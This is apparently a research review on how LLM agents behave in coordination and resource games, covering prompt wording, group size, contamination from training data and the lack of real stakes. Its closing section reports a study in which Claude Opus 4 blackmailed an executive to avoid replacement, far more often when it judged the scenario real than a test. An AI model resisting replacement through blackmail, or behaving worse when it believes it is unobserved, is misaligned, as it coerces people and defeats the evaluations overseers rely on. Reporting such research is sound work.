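These models are now outdated, and the results of later studies are more mixed. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues built software that runs such games automatically and used it to collect 72,000 decisions from four models in five languages. Native speakers corrected the translations. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to cooperate more in English than in the other languages. In a game where players gain by matching each other's choice, Mistral Large was the least consistent across languages, while Llama 3.1 405B behaved much the same in all of them.

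Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, extended the software to groups of three. Each player either kept 10 points or put them into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied and divided equally. When prompted to cooperate, GPT-4o contributed substantially more often in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large's rates were nearly identical in the two languages. When prompted to be selfish, all three models contributed at most 2% of the time in both languages. Huynh and colleagues conclude that language sometimes matters as much as the choice of model. Their results support an effect of language in some cases, though with only six to ten runs per condition, and also show that a direct instruction can eliminate that effect.

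They also multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 or by 10, which leaves the best choice in every situation unchanged. GPT-4o became more selfish as the numbers shrank, and Mistral Large became more selfish as they grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese with the smallest numbers, apparently misread the scale and tried to collect penalties instead of avoiding them. The payoffs of +1 and −1 in the El Farol runs are just as arbitrary, so a few of those games would be worth rerunning with +10 and −10.

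Some changes of wording have no effect. Buscemi and colleagues retold the prisoner's dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, with starvation in place of numerical penalties. Cooperation stayed as high as before, although the models could name the underlying game when asked. Assigning the players famous identities did change their behavior, and predictably so. For example, a player cast as Hitler always betrayed one cast as Gandhi.

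Researchers have studied the order of the options less than the story or language. In both prisoner's dilemma experiments, the defecting choice was "Option A", so a model that tended to pick the first option would have appeared selfish. Swapping the labels in half the runs would rule out this explanation without adding runs.

### The same model under different rules

The evidence on rules is clearer because *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) mostly changed one thing at a time. It used the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, they are in a deadlock, because every fork is taken and nobody can eat until somebody gives one up. Programs that lock shared files or database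 records can deadlock in the same way.

A deadlock differs from an overload in El Farol because there are enough forks for every philosopher to eat in turn. Two can eat at a time, and both put their forks down afterwards, so the difficulty is getting the order right.

Each episode lasted up to 30 steps. At each step, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it held, or wait. The default prompt included the problem's name, a warning about deadlock and an instruction to maximize the group's meals. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted an episode as deadlocked if at any point all the forks were taken and nobody could eat, or if the 30 steps ran out before everyone had eaten a target number of meals. They ran 20 episodes per condition for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, and 30 for the other players. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

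| Player | Deadlock, all acting at once | Meals per step, all acting at once | Deadlock, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.446 | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 0.455 | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 0.437 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0.271 | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 | 0% (0–11.4) |
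| Random choice | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.303 | 0% (0–11.4) |

The intervals are so wide that GPT-5.2 can't be told apart from random choice, and most of the other models can't be told apart from each other. The effect of taking turns is still large enough to see. Gemini went from the worst result to a perfect one, while Claude did about as badly as before. In the turn-taking episodes that failed, Claude spent roughly 36% of its actions waiting, and time ran out. An engineer who had tested only simultaneous play would have wrongly preferred Claude to Gemini for a system in which agents take turns.

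In simultaneous play, Claude and Grok deadlocked several times as often as random players but served nearly 50% more meals. Whether they did worse than chance depends on whether an operator cares more about avoiding deadlock or getting work done.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash and simultaneous play, and varied the messages and the prompt.

| Condition, five Gemini agents | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per step |
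|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, no messages | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 |
| Prompt without a stated goal | 20 | 100% (83.9–100) | 0 |
| Prompt to predict what the neighbors will do | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.585 |
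| Prompt to wait sometimes before grabbing | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.275 |
| Prompt with a fixed grab order | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.733 |

The difference between one round of messages and three is probably the most useful result here. With a single round, the agents announce their plans at the same time, so they can't adjust to each other before acting. With more rounds, they can revise their plans before anyone picks up a fork. The agents did what they had announced about 76% of the time, which was evidently enough for communication to help. An experimenter who tried only one round could have wrongly concluded that communication doesn't help this model. However, according to Hasan and BusiReddyGari, three rounds require four to five times as many model calls per episode.

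The successful prompts supply part of the answer. In the grab-order prompt, even-numbered philosophers always take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, which prevents a full circle of waiting. The agents only have to follow the rule, and a few lines of code in the scaffold could enforce it without a language model. Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe the prompt about predicting neighbors as an instruction to reason that specifies no coordination rule. But the prompt also advises agents to consider waiting if everyone is likely to grab at once, so its success doesn't show that reasoning about others was enough. The prompt that tells agents to wait sometimes removes deadlock but yields slightly fewer meals than random play.

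Hasan and BusiReddyGari go too far in concluding that the protocol, and not the model's capability, determines whether a group coordinates. They ran these variations only on Gemini, chosen because it failed most, and the five models' deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% under a single protocol. The standard deviation of the deadlock rate is about 25 percentage points across the five models with the default prompt, and about 51 points across the five prompts with Gemini. Changing the prompt moved the result about twice as much as changing the model, although the experimenters picked prompts that they expected to differ.

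### From five agents to ten

With ten philosophers instead of five, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90.0% to 10.0% (3.5–25.6), and Llama's from 76.7% to 16.7% (7.3–33.6), with 30 episodes each. A deadlock requires everyone at the table to be stuck at once, which is less likely with ten, so the drop doesn't show that larger groups coordinate better. The number of forks also doubled, so no philosopher faced more competition than before. Random players' deadlock rate fell too, from 13.3% to zero, although each still ate about 0.06 meals per step.

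Predicting Gemini's 10% deadlock rate with ten philosophers from its 90% rate with five requires an assumption about when deadlock can occur. Suppose it occurs when all the philosophers reach for the same side, and each does so independently with some fixed probability. If this can happen only on the first move, a 90% rate with five philosophers implies 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% with ten. If it can instead happen at each of the 30 steps, a 90% rate over the episode corresponds to about 7.4% per step. Squaring that gives 0.55% per step with ten philosophers, or about 15% over the episode.

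The measured 10% is much closer to the second account's prediction of 15% than to the first's 81%. But both accounts start from the same five-agent rate of 90%, and a researcher who knew only that rate would have had no reason to choose one prediction over the other. Even extrapolating from five agents to ten requires a correct account of how the failure arises.

These prompts state the number of players, so changing the group size also changes the wording. A model might act differently merely because the prompt contains "ten" instead of "five".

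### From four agents to thousands

The best evidence on much larger groups comes from a different kind of game, the naming game, which Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Randomly paired agents each pick one of two words and score if they match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. To simulate thousands of agents, Flint and colleagues first recorded in a table how likely a model was to pick each word for every possible memory. They checked that small groups simulated from the table behaved like small groups of live models, then used the table to simulate the larger groups.

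Both words carry the same reward, so the labels should make no difference. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, groups of ten 72.0%, groups of 100 98.1%, and groups of 1,000 practically always. A few chance matches early on can decide which word a small group adopts, but chance averages out in a large group, so a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome every time. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to roughly 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

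A small simulation can even give the opposite result from a large one. Single Llama agents favored "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A researcher who tested three or four agents, as Mori and Johnson did in El Farol, would have missed the reversal. With two other word pairs, large Llama populations often failed to agree on a word.

The naming game rewards players for choosing alike and El Farol rewards them for choosing differently, so the naming-game results don't carry over directly. But chance variation averages out in larger groups in both games, and this can greatly change the overload rate. If four players choose independently whether to compete for two places, they overload the resource in 24% of rounds when each goes 45% of the time, and in 39% when each goes 55% of the time. With 1,000 players and 500 places, overload occurs in fewer than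 0.1% of rounds when each goes 45% of the time, and in 99.9% when each goes 55% of the time. A change of wording that has a modest effect among four players could therefore determine whether a large population ever overloads the resource.

That calculation assumes that players choose independently. If any two players' choices instead have a correlation of 0.1, and total demand roughly follows a bell curve, the overload rates for 1,000 players are about 37% and 62%. A four-player experiment can easily miss a correlation that small, so it can't show whether to believe these rates or the very different ones that assume independence. Mori and Johnson call experiments with 100 to 1,000 agents critical for practical relevance.

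Flint and colleagues' method could be used to study large groups with less computation than running them live. An experimenter could measure a model's probability of answering GO for each attendance history, then use those probabilities to simulate the group. With four players and a memory of five rounds, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible histories. With 1,000 players there are about 10¹⁵, so the experimenter would have to sample histories or group similar ones together. The experimenter would also have to repeat the measurements at each group size, because the prompt includes the number of players. This approach would leave out the scaffold, but it would replace guesswork about the effect of group size with a calculation that a few live runs could check.

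### Sampling prompts

A fair reply is that sensitivity to prompts is itself a finding about language models, and that deployed agents have prompts too. Hasan and BusiReddyGari take this view, arguing that agents receive their coordination rules through the prompt, so a failure that disappears with a better prompt helps show how to build the system. This is a good answer for a company that writes all of its agents' prompts.

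If a thousand owners each write their agents' prompts independently, individual quirks largely cancel out, and total demand reflects the average prompt. But if most owners keep the default text of the same popular framework, one sentence in that text changes the behavior of all their agents at once, and the differences between prompts in an experiment directly indicate how wrong a forecast could be.

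An experimenter can measure those differences by treating prompts as a sample, in the way a pollster treats voters. The first step is to describe the range of prompts of interest before running anything: paraphrases of the rules, different orders of the options, several languages and stories, and the sort of role descriptions that real owners write. The experimenter then draws k prompts from that range and runs the game m times with each. The overload rate in run j with prompt i is

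y_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij,

where μ is the average over all prompts, a_i is the effect of the particular prompt, and e_ij is the variation between runs with an identical prompt. Reporting the variance of a beside the variance of e lets a reader see whether the result depends more on the wording or on chance. The uncertainty in the average follows from both:

Var(estimate of μ) = Var(a)/k + Var(e)/(km).

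Extra runs reduce only the second term. If the first term is large, an experimenter who repeats one prompt a thousand times gets a very precise estimate for that prompt but learns little about other prompts.

The personality runs give a rough estimate of how much results vary between prompts. Their four overload rates have a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, compared with about four points from chance alone for a rate measured over 100 independent rounds. If prompts in general varied as much as these four, it would take about 90 of them to reduce the standard error of the average to three points. They probably vary less, because Mori and Johnson wrote these four to be different, and paraphrases of neutral instructions should produce more similar rates. Prompts that recommend an action should be grouped separately to show how much of the variation comes from models following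 the recommendation.

Buscemi and colleagues come close to this method by giving each model one score for variability between repetitions and another for inconsistency between languages. But they divide each score by the highest value any model reached, so readers can rank the models on either score but can't tell which source of variation is larger. They also calculate variability between repetitions from the variance of all the results together, which includes differences between languages and personalities. Publishing the two raw variances, with the repetitions kept separate, would fix both problems.

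An experimenter comparing two models should run both under every prompt and look at the difference each time. Mori and Johnson's claim that large models overload a resource more than small ones would be much stronger if it held under, say, 27 of 30 prompts. The claim could hold even if overload rates varied widely between prompts, because a prompt that raises both models' rates by the same amount does not change the difference.

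Even a broad sample of prompts tests only the effect of wording. In DPBench, Gemini's deadlock rate was 85% when agents remembered the last three steps, 90% when they remembered the last five, and 80% when memory was combined with a single round of messages. These results alone would make the failure look robust, but it almost disappeared when there were ten agents at the table.

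## Recognition of textbook games from training data

Rewording a game does not erase what a language model has learned about it. Economists, physicists and computer scientists have written about El Farol, the prisoner's dilemma and the dining philosophers for decades, and much of that writing is in language models' training data. Contamination is the presence of a game, its analysis or its known results in that data. When a game is contaminated, a good score on it no longer shows how the model would do on a game it wasn't trained on.

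The material a model could memorize differs by game. For the dining philosophers problem, textbooks give a fixed order for picking up forks that prevents deadlock. The prisoner's dilemma has a standard answer for a single round, which is to defect, and many experiments have measured how often people cooperate anyway. El Farol has a famous result, that simulated attendance swings around the crowding limit, but no winning strategy to memorize.

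### Solutions, human results and genres

The simplest thing a model can recall about a textbook game is its solution. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that models playing well-known games retrieve the classical answer instead of computing it from the payoffs. It predicts that in unfamiliar games they will depart from the classical answer and make different mistakes from humans. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) offers some support. It reports that adding solved examples to the prompt reduced success on games with two actions per player from 34% to 10%, possibly because the models copied the examples instead of working out the new game.

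A model may also recall how people behave in a game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. People often reject offers below about a third of the sum, although they would earn more by accepting any positive offer. A model that also rejects low offers may be weighing fairness, or it may be reproducing experimental results from its training data.

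A model may recognize only the type of game, without recalling any particular result. Identifying it as a coordination puzzle still gives the model a reason to reason about what the other players expect, whereas a deployed agent that gets an error from a busy service may never take other users into account.

In a small test of recognition, Takata and colleagues shortened "El Farol Bar" to "Bar" in their simulation's prompt, and the agents behaved in much the same way. This change disguises the game only slightly, but their main result probably didn't depend on a remembered figure, since the agents never learned how many others were inside. Replacing the bar with a library had a larger effect. Agents had gathered in groups before entering the bar, but they went to the library individually. This difference presumably comes from what the model knows about bars and libraries, not from game theory,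 so changing a game's setting can remove one set of associations and add another.

### The dispute over naming-game conventions

The most detailed argument about contamination concerns the naming game, in which paired agents score by choosing the same name. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 agents and ten letters as names. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt described a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and didn't mention a population. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, and with each model the group settled on a single letter. They concluded that conventions can emerge spontaneously among language models.

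Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the simulation code pares down an agent's list of names after a match, which makes repeating the winning name trivial. Their larger objection was that the models may already know how such games go. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the reported conventions are indistinguishable from recall. In the abstract they posted in May 2025, they went further and claimed that data leakage explains the results better.

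The objection about the code doesn't fit the published figures very well. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 chose M in 0.3% of cases after a match on Q, which would have been impossible if the code had removed M from its options. At least in that test, the model itself was repeating the successful letter.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) responded to the recall objection by arguing that the models had recognized a different game. They asked eight models, five times each, whether they were facing one opponent or a population. Every answer was one opponent, whereas most research on the naming game involves populations. The reply adds that sticking with the first successful name, as the models recommended, would hinder agreement across a population because different pairs would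 settle on different names.

Suppose every agent keeps its letter after a match and takes its partner's letter after a mismatch. When an agent playing Q meets one playing M, they trade letters, so a population that starts with 12 agents on each letter will always have 12 on each. Agreement across the whole group therefore has to come from departures from this rule. Llama 3.1 followed this rule closely in its second interaction, keeping its letter after 99.4% of matches and switching after 97.3% of mismatches.

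Those departures appear by the third interaction. Under the rule, an agent that has played Q against M and then M against Q should play Q next, but it played M 55% of the time. With the letters in its history reversed, it should play M, and it did so 85% of the time. These uneven responses favor M, a preference found in no textbook.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also point out that a minority of agents who always play another letter can overturn a convention, which shouldn't happen if the group is following a memorized script. But the models may have memorized this effect too, because published experiments with people report it, with a tipping point near 25% of the group. The size of the minority needed is stronger evidence against memorization, because it ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter, which is hard to explain as recall of the published figure. Some Llama 3.1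 populations abandoned a convention with no such minority present.

The phrase "observationally equivalent" is therefore too strong. Recognizing the type of game may well explain why an agent repeats a successful letter, but not which letter the group settles on or how it comes to agree. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) also reports that agreement can begin without stated rewards. In its naming game with 24 GPT-4o agents, one name became more common than the others even though the prompt had no payoff rule from which the agents could recognize a coordination game.

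Barrie and Törnberg's argument is stronger when applied to people. They ask what evidence it would take to believe that models organize themselves as human populations do, and a model that has read about human conventions can't easily supply it. But Flint Ashery and colleagues had said that they weren't using the models as stand-ins for people, so the two sides are partly arguing about different claims.

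A later experiment found that agents can agree quickly because they see the names in the same order, which can look like recall of the game. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve small open-weight models. In the naming game, six of them reached agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the measure could detect it. For the five with surviving records, the first 20 pairs all matched on the first name in the list, which had the same order for every agent. When each agent got its own shuffled list of the ten names, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree. They still chose the same name as before, so they also had a shared preference for the name itself.

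Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists. They had also found that agents offered the whole alphabet overwhelmingly chose A, a letter their main experiment didn't include. An experimenter can check for such preferences before running a game. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), the model chose almost evenly among ten letters across 2,000 prompts without any history.

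### Disguises and altered payoffs

Researchers usually try to prevent recognition by hiding the game's name. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the players choose between blue and yellow, and the prompt mentions neither prisoners nor the name of the game. But the payoffs are the familiar ones, and a model may recognize the game from them.

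Models can recognize a familiar game even when its name and symbols are changed. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) includes a version of tic-tac-toe that omits the name and replaces X and O with B and W. Over 100 games per version, the models played about as well as they did in the original, and summaries of their reasoning often named tic-tac-toe. The experimenters take this as a sign that the models reason about the position instead of matching memorized ones. But a model that recognizes the game can also use what it remembers about it, so steady performance doesn't rule out recall.

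Removing familiar wording from the training data wouldn't solve the problem either. *soft contamination* searched the training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", texts that have the same content as a test item in different words. It found them for 76% of the CodeForces programming problems it checked and for every problem in MBPP, another programming test. Training on such duplicates raised scores by up to 22 percentage points. By the same logic, a model trained on many explanations of El Farol can benefit from them without having seen a particular prompt.

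Changing the payoffs gives a sharper test, because a model that relies on the game's name to recall the answer will then get it wrong. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma that keeps its name and prison story but reverses who goes free when only one player defects.

Bin Tareaf applied the same idea to several games. In the altered ultimatum game, the players split 100 points, and a player who rejected an offer received 40. Rejecting was therefore the better choice for any offer below 40. Every model faced the same fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50.

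Only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, set the right threshold for accepting offers. The only model trained to reason at length, it rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which gave it 7 and 3 points less than the 40 it would have received by rejecting them. Its threshold was about a third of the sum, where human players conventionally set theirs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. It apparently didn't respond to the payoffs at all, and it wasn't recalling human behavior either, since people reject low offers.

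The prisoner's dilemma gave a similar result. Players often defect in the last round because the other side can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better, which removed any reason to defect. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of the ten models with usable results defected in the last round this way.

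The altered naming game, which rewarded agents for choosing *different* names, is the closest to El Farol. Bin Tareaf reports that conventions still formed after the payoff change, and treats this as evidence of robustness. But agents who follow their payoffs should stop agreeing when agreement loses them points. If they kept agreeing, the result is robust only in the sense that the incentives made no difference, and such models may not spread out over a shared resource even when rewarded for it.

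Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside of play, whether they recognized the games. Their answers didn't predict any of the measured behavior. Asking a model about a game, as Barrie and Törnberg do, can therefore show that it knows the game, but not that it uses that knowledge when it plays.

These results come from small models run on one consumer graphics card, and R1-Distill completed only part of the program, so the results don't establish how leading models would behave. But they show why an experimenter should alter payoffs as well as stories.

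### Games that did not exist before

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids some contamination by having models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. It argues that the existing literature gives a model little help against other language models because that literature did not yet include such contests. This argument weakens every year as researchers publish more of these experiments and later models train on the results.

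Inventing new games is a more lasting way to guard against recognition. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) started with a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 dollars and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one dollar less than the other. They wrote instructions that gave GPT-4o agents different depths of strategic reasoning, and used existing human data to choose the mixture of agents. Months later, they created 883,320 games by combining different ranges of choices, bonuses and ways of awarding money, including some that were cooperative and others that were zero-sum. They drew 1,500 of these games at random and had 4,500 people each play one.

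In the average game, the agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the special instructions, and 1.38 times as much as the symmetric equilibrium did. Manning and Horton drew the games at random from a set of 883,320 that they had defined beforehand, so the uncertainty they calculated applies to the whole set, even if a few of its games are familiar.

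The experiment predicts how people play a game for the first time, not how deployed agents behave, but a similar design would work for agents. An experimenter could define a large set of resource games by varying the number of players, the capacity, the payoffs, the feedback and the story, and then sample games from that set. The models would probably still recognize the genre of many of the games, but they would have no published result to repeat for a particular combination of features. To forecast behavior in deployment, the experimenter would also have to replace the human data with data from deployed agents.

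### Which way recall pushes the result

Recalling a textbook game can make a simulated group look better coordinated than it would be on a service that nobody had labeled as a coordination problem. For example, a model might remember that attendance at El Farol averages around capacity and therefore go with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of players. In Mori and Johnson's four-player game, a group of such models would overload the resource much less often than players at the equilibrium. The large models in that experiment overloaded it even more often than equilibrium players would, so they evidently weren't relying on this memory.

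A model that recognizes a game can also reproduce the failure the game is famous for, as with the pointless last-round defection. A model that knows every shared forecast fails in the El Farol bar problem might try to outguess the crowd and make attendance swing more. Models also sometimes fail to use a solution they remember. The five Gemini agents usually deadlocked even though Hasan and BusiReddyGari's default prompt named the dining philosophers problem.

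### El Farol as a job queue

To find which way recognition shifts behavior in the El Farol game, an experimenter could recast the game as a job queue. Four programs share a pool of machines that can handle two jobs a minute. Every minute, each program submits its job or holds it. If at most two submit, each submitter gains a point and each holder loses one. If three or four submit, the payoffs are reversed. A list of past submissions replaces the attendance figures.

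The payoffs are exactly those of the four-player bar game, so the equilibrium overload rate is again about 57%. A real queue wouldn't reward anyone for holding a job, but the first comparison has to keep that reward so that the payoffs match. The experimenter can then run both stories again with a payoff of zero for holding a job or staying home, which lowers the equilibrium overload rate to 31%.

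| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Overload is about equal in both stories and falls with the new payoff | The models respond to the payoffs, and recognizing the bar matters little |
| Overload is about equal in both stories and stays put under the new payoff | The models recognize the disguised game and follow a remembered answer, or they ignore the payoffs |
| Overload is lower in the bar story | Recall helps the models coordinate, so the bar game is too optimistic about an unlabeled queue |
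| Overload is higher in the bar story | The story brings out the textbook failure, or the models associate bars with going out |

Two of these results have more than one explanation, so the experiment needs further conditions. If overload doesn't respond to the new payoff, the experimenter can make holding the better choice whatever the others do. A model that still submits isn't responding to its payoffs. If the bar story produces more overload, the experimenter can add a sentence to the queue prompt identifying the game as the El Farol bar problem. The story and payoffs stay the same, so a shift toward the bar results would point to recall. Bin Tareaf's experiment includes a condition in which the prompt names the game. Testing a few other unfamiliar stories would help show whether the job queue has associations of its own.

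Each version needs many separate runs, because rounds within a run affect one another through the attendance history.

### When deployed models use the same memory

An experimenter could reply that none of this matters for forecasting, because the deployed model has the same training data as the model in the game, and whatever it remembers is part of its behavior. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that people learn from research too, and that economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than others do. A forecast of human behavior would still include economists, even though their training affects how they act.

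The reply holds if the deployed agent's situation also leads it to recall the textbook game. That is plausible when agents bid for computing time under written rules, or when an operator tells them how many others are waiting and asks them to hold back. Their prompts would then resemble the game, so removing recall from the experiment would make it less realistic.

A coding agent can't recognize a textbook game from an error saying only that it has sent too many requests, because the message doesn't give the number of competitors, the capacity or a payoff for waiting. The agent may well remember something useful, but it is more likely to be documentation on how to retry a request than an article about the El Farol bar problem. If the scaffold handles the error, the model's memory doesn't affect the response.

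An experimenter can also add the sentence that names El Farol to a prompt copied from a real deployment and see whether the agent behaves differently. If it does, the agent wasn't making full use of what it had learned about El Farol in training without that sentence, and results from a recognizable bar game are a poor guide to how it will behave in deployment.

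## The absence of real stakes and the awareness of being tested

Even in a game that is new to every model, the payoffs are only text. In Mori and Johnson's game, a player's next prompt reports a payoff of +1 after a win and −1 after a loss, and a player that loses simply continues to the next round. Mori and Johnson count overloads with grid failures and safety violations in mind, but the prompts describe attendance at a bar.

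In Johnson's experiment with seven small models, outside code keeps the score and doesn't pass the payoff to the models. Johnson points out that on a real device every attempt to use the resource drains the battery, takes computation and causes wear, so a device that tried every time would exhaust itself. But his payoff rule deducts nothing for an attempt.

In the four-player bar game with two places, charging half a point for each GO changes the equilibrium condition to p³ − 3p² + 0.75 = 0. Each player then goes 55% of the time instead of 65%, and the overload rate falls from 57% to about 40%.

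### Where a model's motives come from

A model in a game pursues +1s because the instruction in its prompt is to collect as many as possible. If the instruction were to collect −1s, it would presumably pursue those instead.

A reward in training changes the model itself, whereas a +1 in a prompt has no effect after the run ends. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A model trained to finish coding tasks may also press on in other settings, including a bar game where pressing on means choosing GO. Such a habit could explain some of the excess demand in Mori and Johnson's games, but their experiment can't distinguish it from obedience to the prompt.

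A deployed agent works on a task that matters to its owner. If an overloaded interface makes it miss a deadline, the owner may lose a customer, though the agent itself loses nothing.

A running model can respond only to its input, so two runs with identical inputs and settings have the same chance of producing each action, even if one controls a power station and the other controls nothing. Real consequences can therefore change an agent's behavior only if they appear in its input, for example as an error message or a shrinking budget, or if they lead somebody to change the agent.

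That somebody is usually the agent's owner. An owner whose agent keeps failing can replace the model, rewrite the prompt, make the agent retry faster, run the work at night or pay for priority. Running work at night relieves crowding, while faster retries make it worse for everybody else. A game with fixed players leaves out these reactions.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, give an idea of how much this selection could matter. They had copies of the same model play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, then compared the results with a standard calculation in which players copy others who earn more. In that calculation, the chance that one player copies another is

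1 / (1 + e^(−βλΔ)),

where Δ is how much more the other player earns, λ is the size of the stakes and β is how strongly players react to differences in earnings. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 1, a player copies the better earner 52% of the time at λ = 1 and practically always at λ = 100. Han and colleagues tried 80 combinations of settings, and in every one, players who always defect were more common at the highest stakes than at the lowest. The language models, which nobody replaced, moved the other way on average, mainly because of two of the five models.

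The calculation allows only four strategies and a crude form of copying, so it's an illustration and not a forecast. But it shows that a game with fixed players could get even the direction of an effect wrong if owners in the real population react to their losses.

### Larger payoffs on paper

Experimenters can easily raise the stakes in a prompt. Han and colleagues, like Huynh and colleagues before them, rescaled every penalty in their game, using ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Across these scales, Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by 8 percentage points, while Grok 4.20 cooperated in as few as 27% and as many as 91% of its decisions.

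The models' behavior doesn't look much like a response to the stakes. It shifted most when the penalties were fractions, and the five models showed no common pattern between ordinary and very large penalties. At the two smallest scales, all five cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. The models may handle decimals oddly, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of how it is written.

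*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that dollar amounts had little effect on how GPT-4o played six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. As first mover, the model cooperated about 95% of the time whether a point was worth $50 or $5,000, even though the higher value raised the largest possible payoff from $4,500 to $450,000.

Newer models are more cautious with large sums, at least when they gamble. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble equally likely to pay half or one and a half times a stated sum. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the expected winnings for certainty when the stated sum was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from nothing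 to about 8%. Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, hardly changed.

Mikaelson and colleagues also had the models choose between gambles for tokens and told them what the tokens would determine. Depending on the version, the tokens would determine extra computing hardware for an AI system, how strongly developers would steer that system toward helpful behavior, or money for a person at ten dollars a token. Eight of the nine models changed their choices in response to at least one of these consequences, nearly always by playing safer. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of them. The consequences were only described in the prompt, and Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on whether the models treated them as real. They also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

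One of their side results is useful for resource games. Rewording the prompt barely changed the models' choices when a low outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, but changed them several times as much when the prompt gave only a low number and left the model to judge how bad it was. Mori and Johnson's prompt calls an overload a "bad outcome" without explaining what an overload does. Adding that explanation might make their results less sensitive to wording, but not necessarily more realistic, because an agent that receives only an error code isn't told the consequences.

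Economists have long had the same worry about experiments with people. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that paid participants nothing, a little or a lot for doing well. Most often, higher pay left average performance unchanged but made results less variable. It improved performance on tasks where extra effort helps, and tended to make people less generous and less willing to take risks. Han and colleagues likewise describe the effect of stakes on human cooperation as usually modest.

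Unpaid experiments can be a fair guide to how people reason and still make them look nicer than they are, because giving away imaginary money costs them nothing. Language models may also look nicer in experiments if they recognize the test.

### When a model says that the scenario is real

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) provides the best-known evidence on this. Claude Opus 4 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that day. The experimenters wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop the replacement. In one version, they told the model that it might be in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and instructed it to consider which before acting.

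In 21.4% of 500 runs, the model wrote that the scenario was real, and it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those runs. It called the scenario an evaluation in 64.8% of the 500 runs and blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of those. In the remaining runs, it did not classify the scenario as either.

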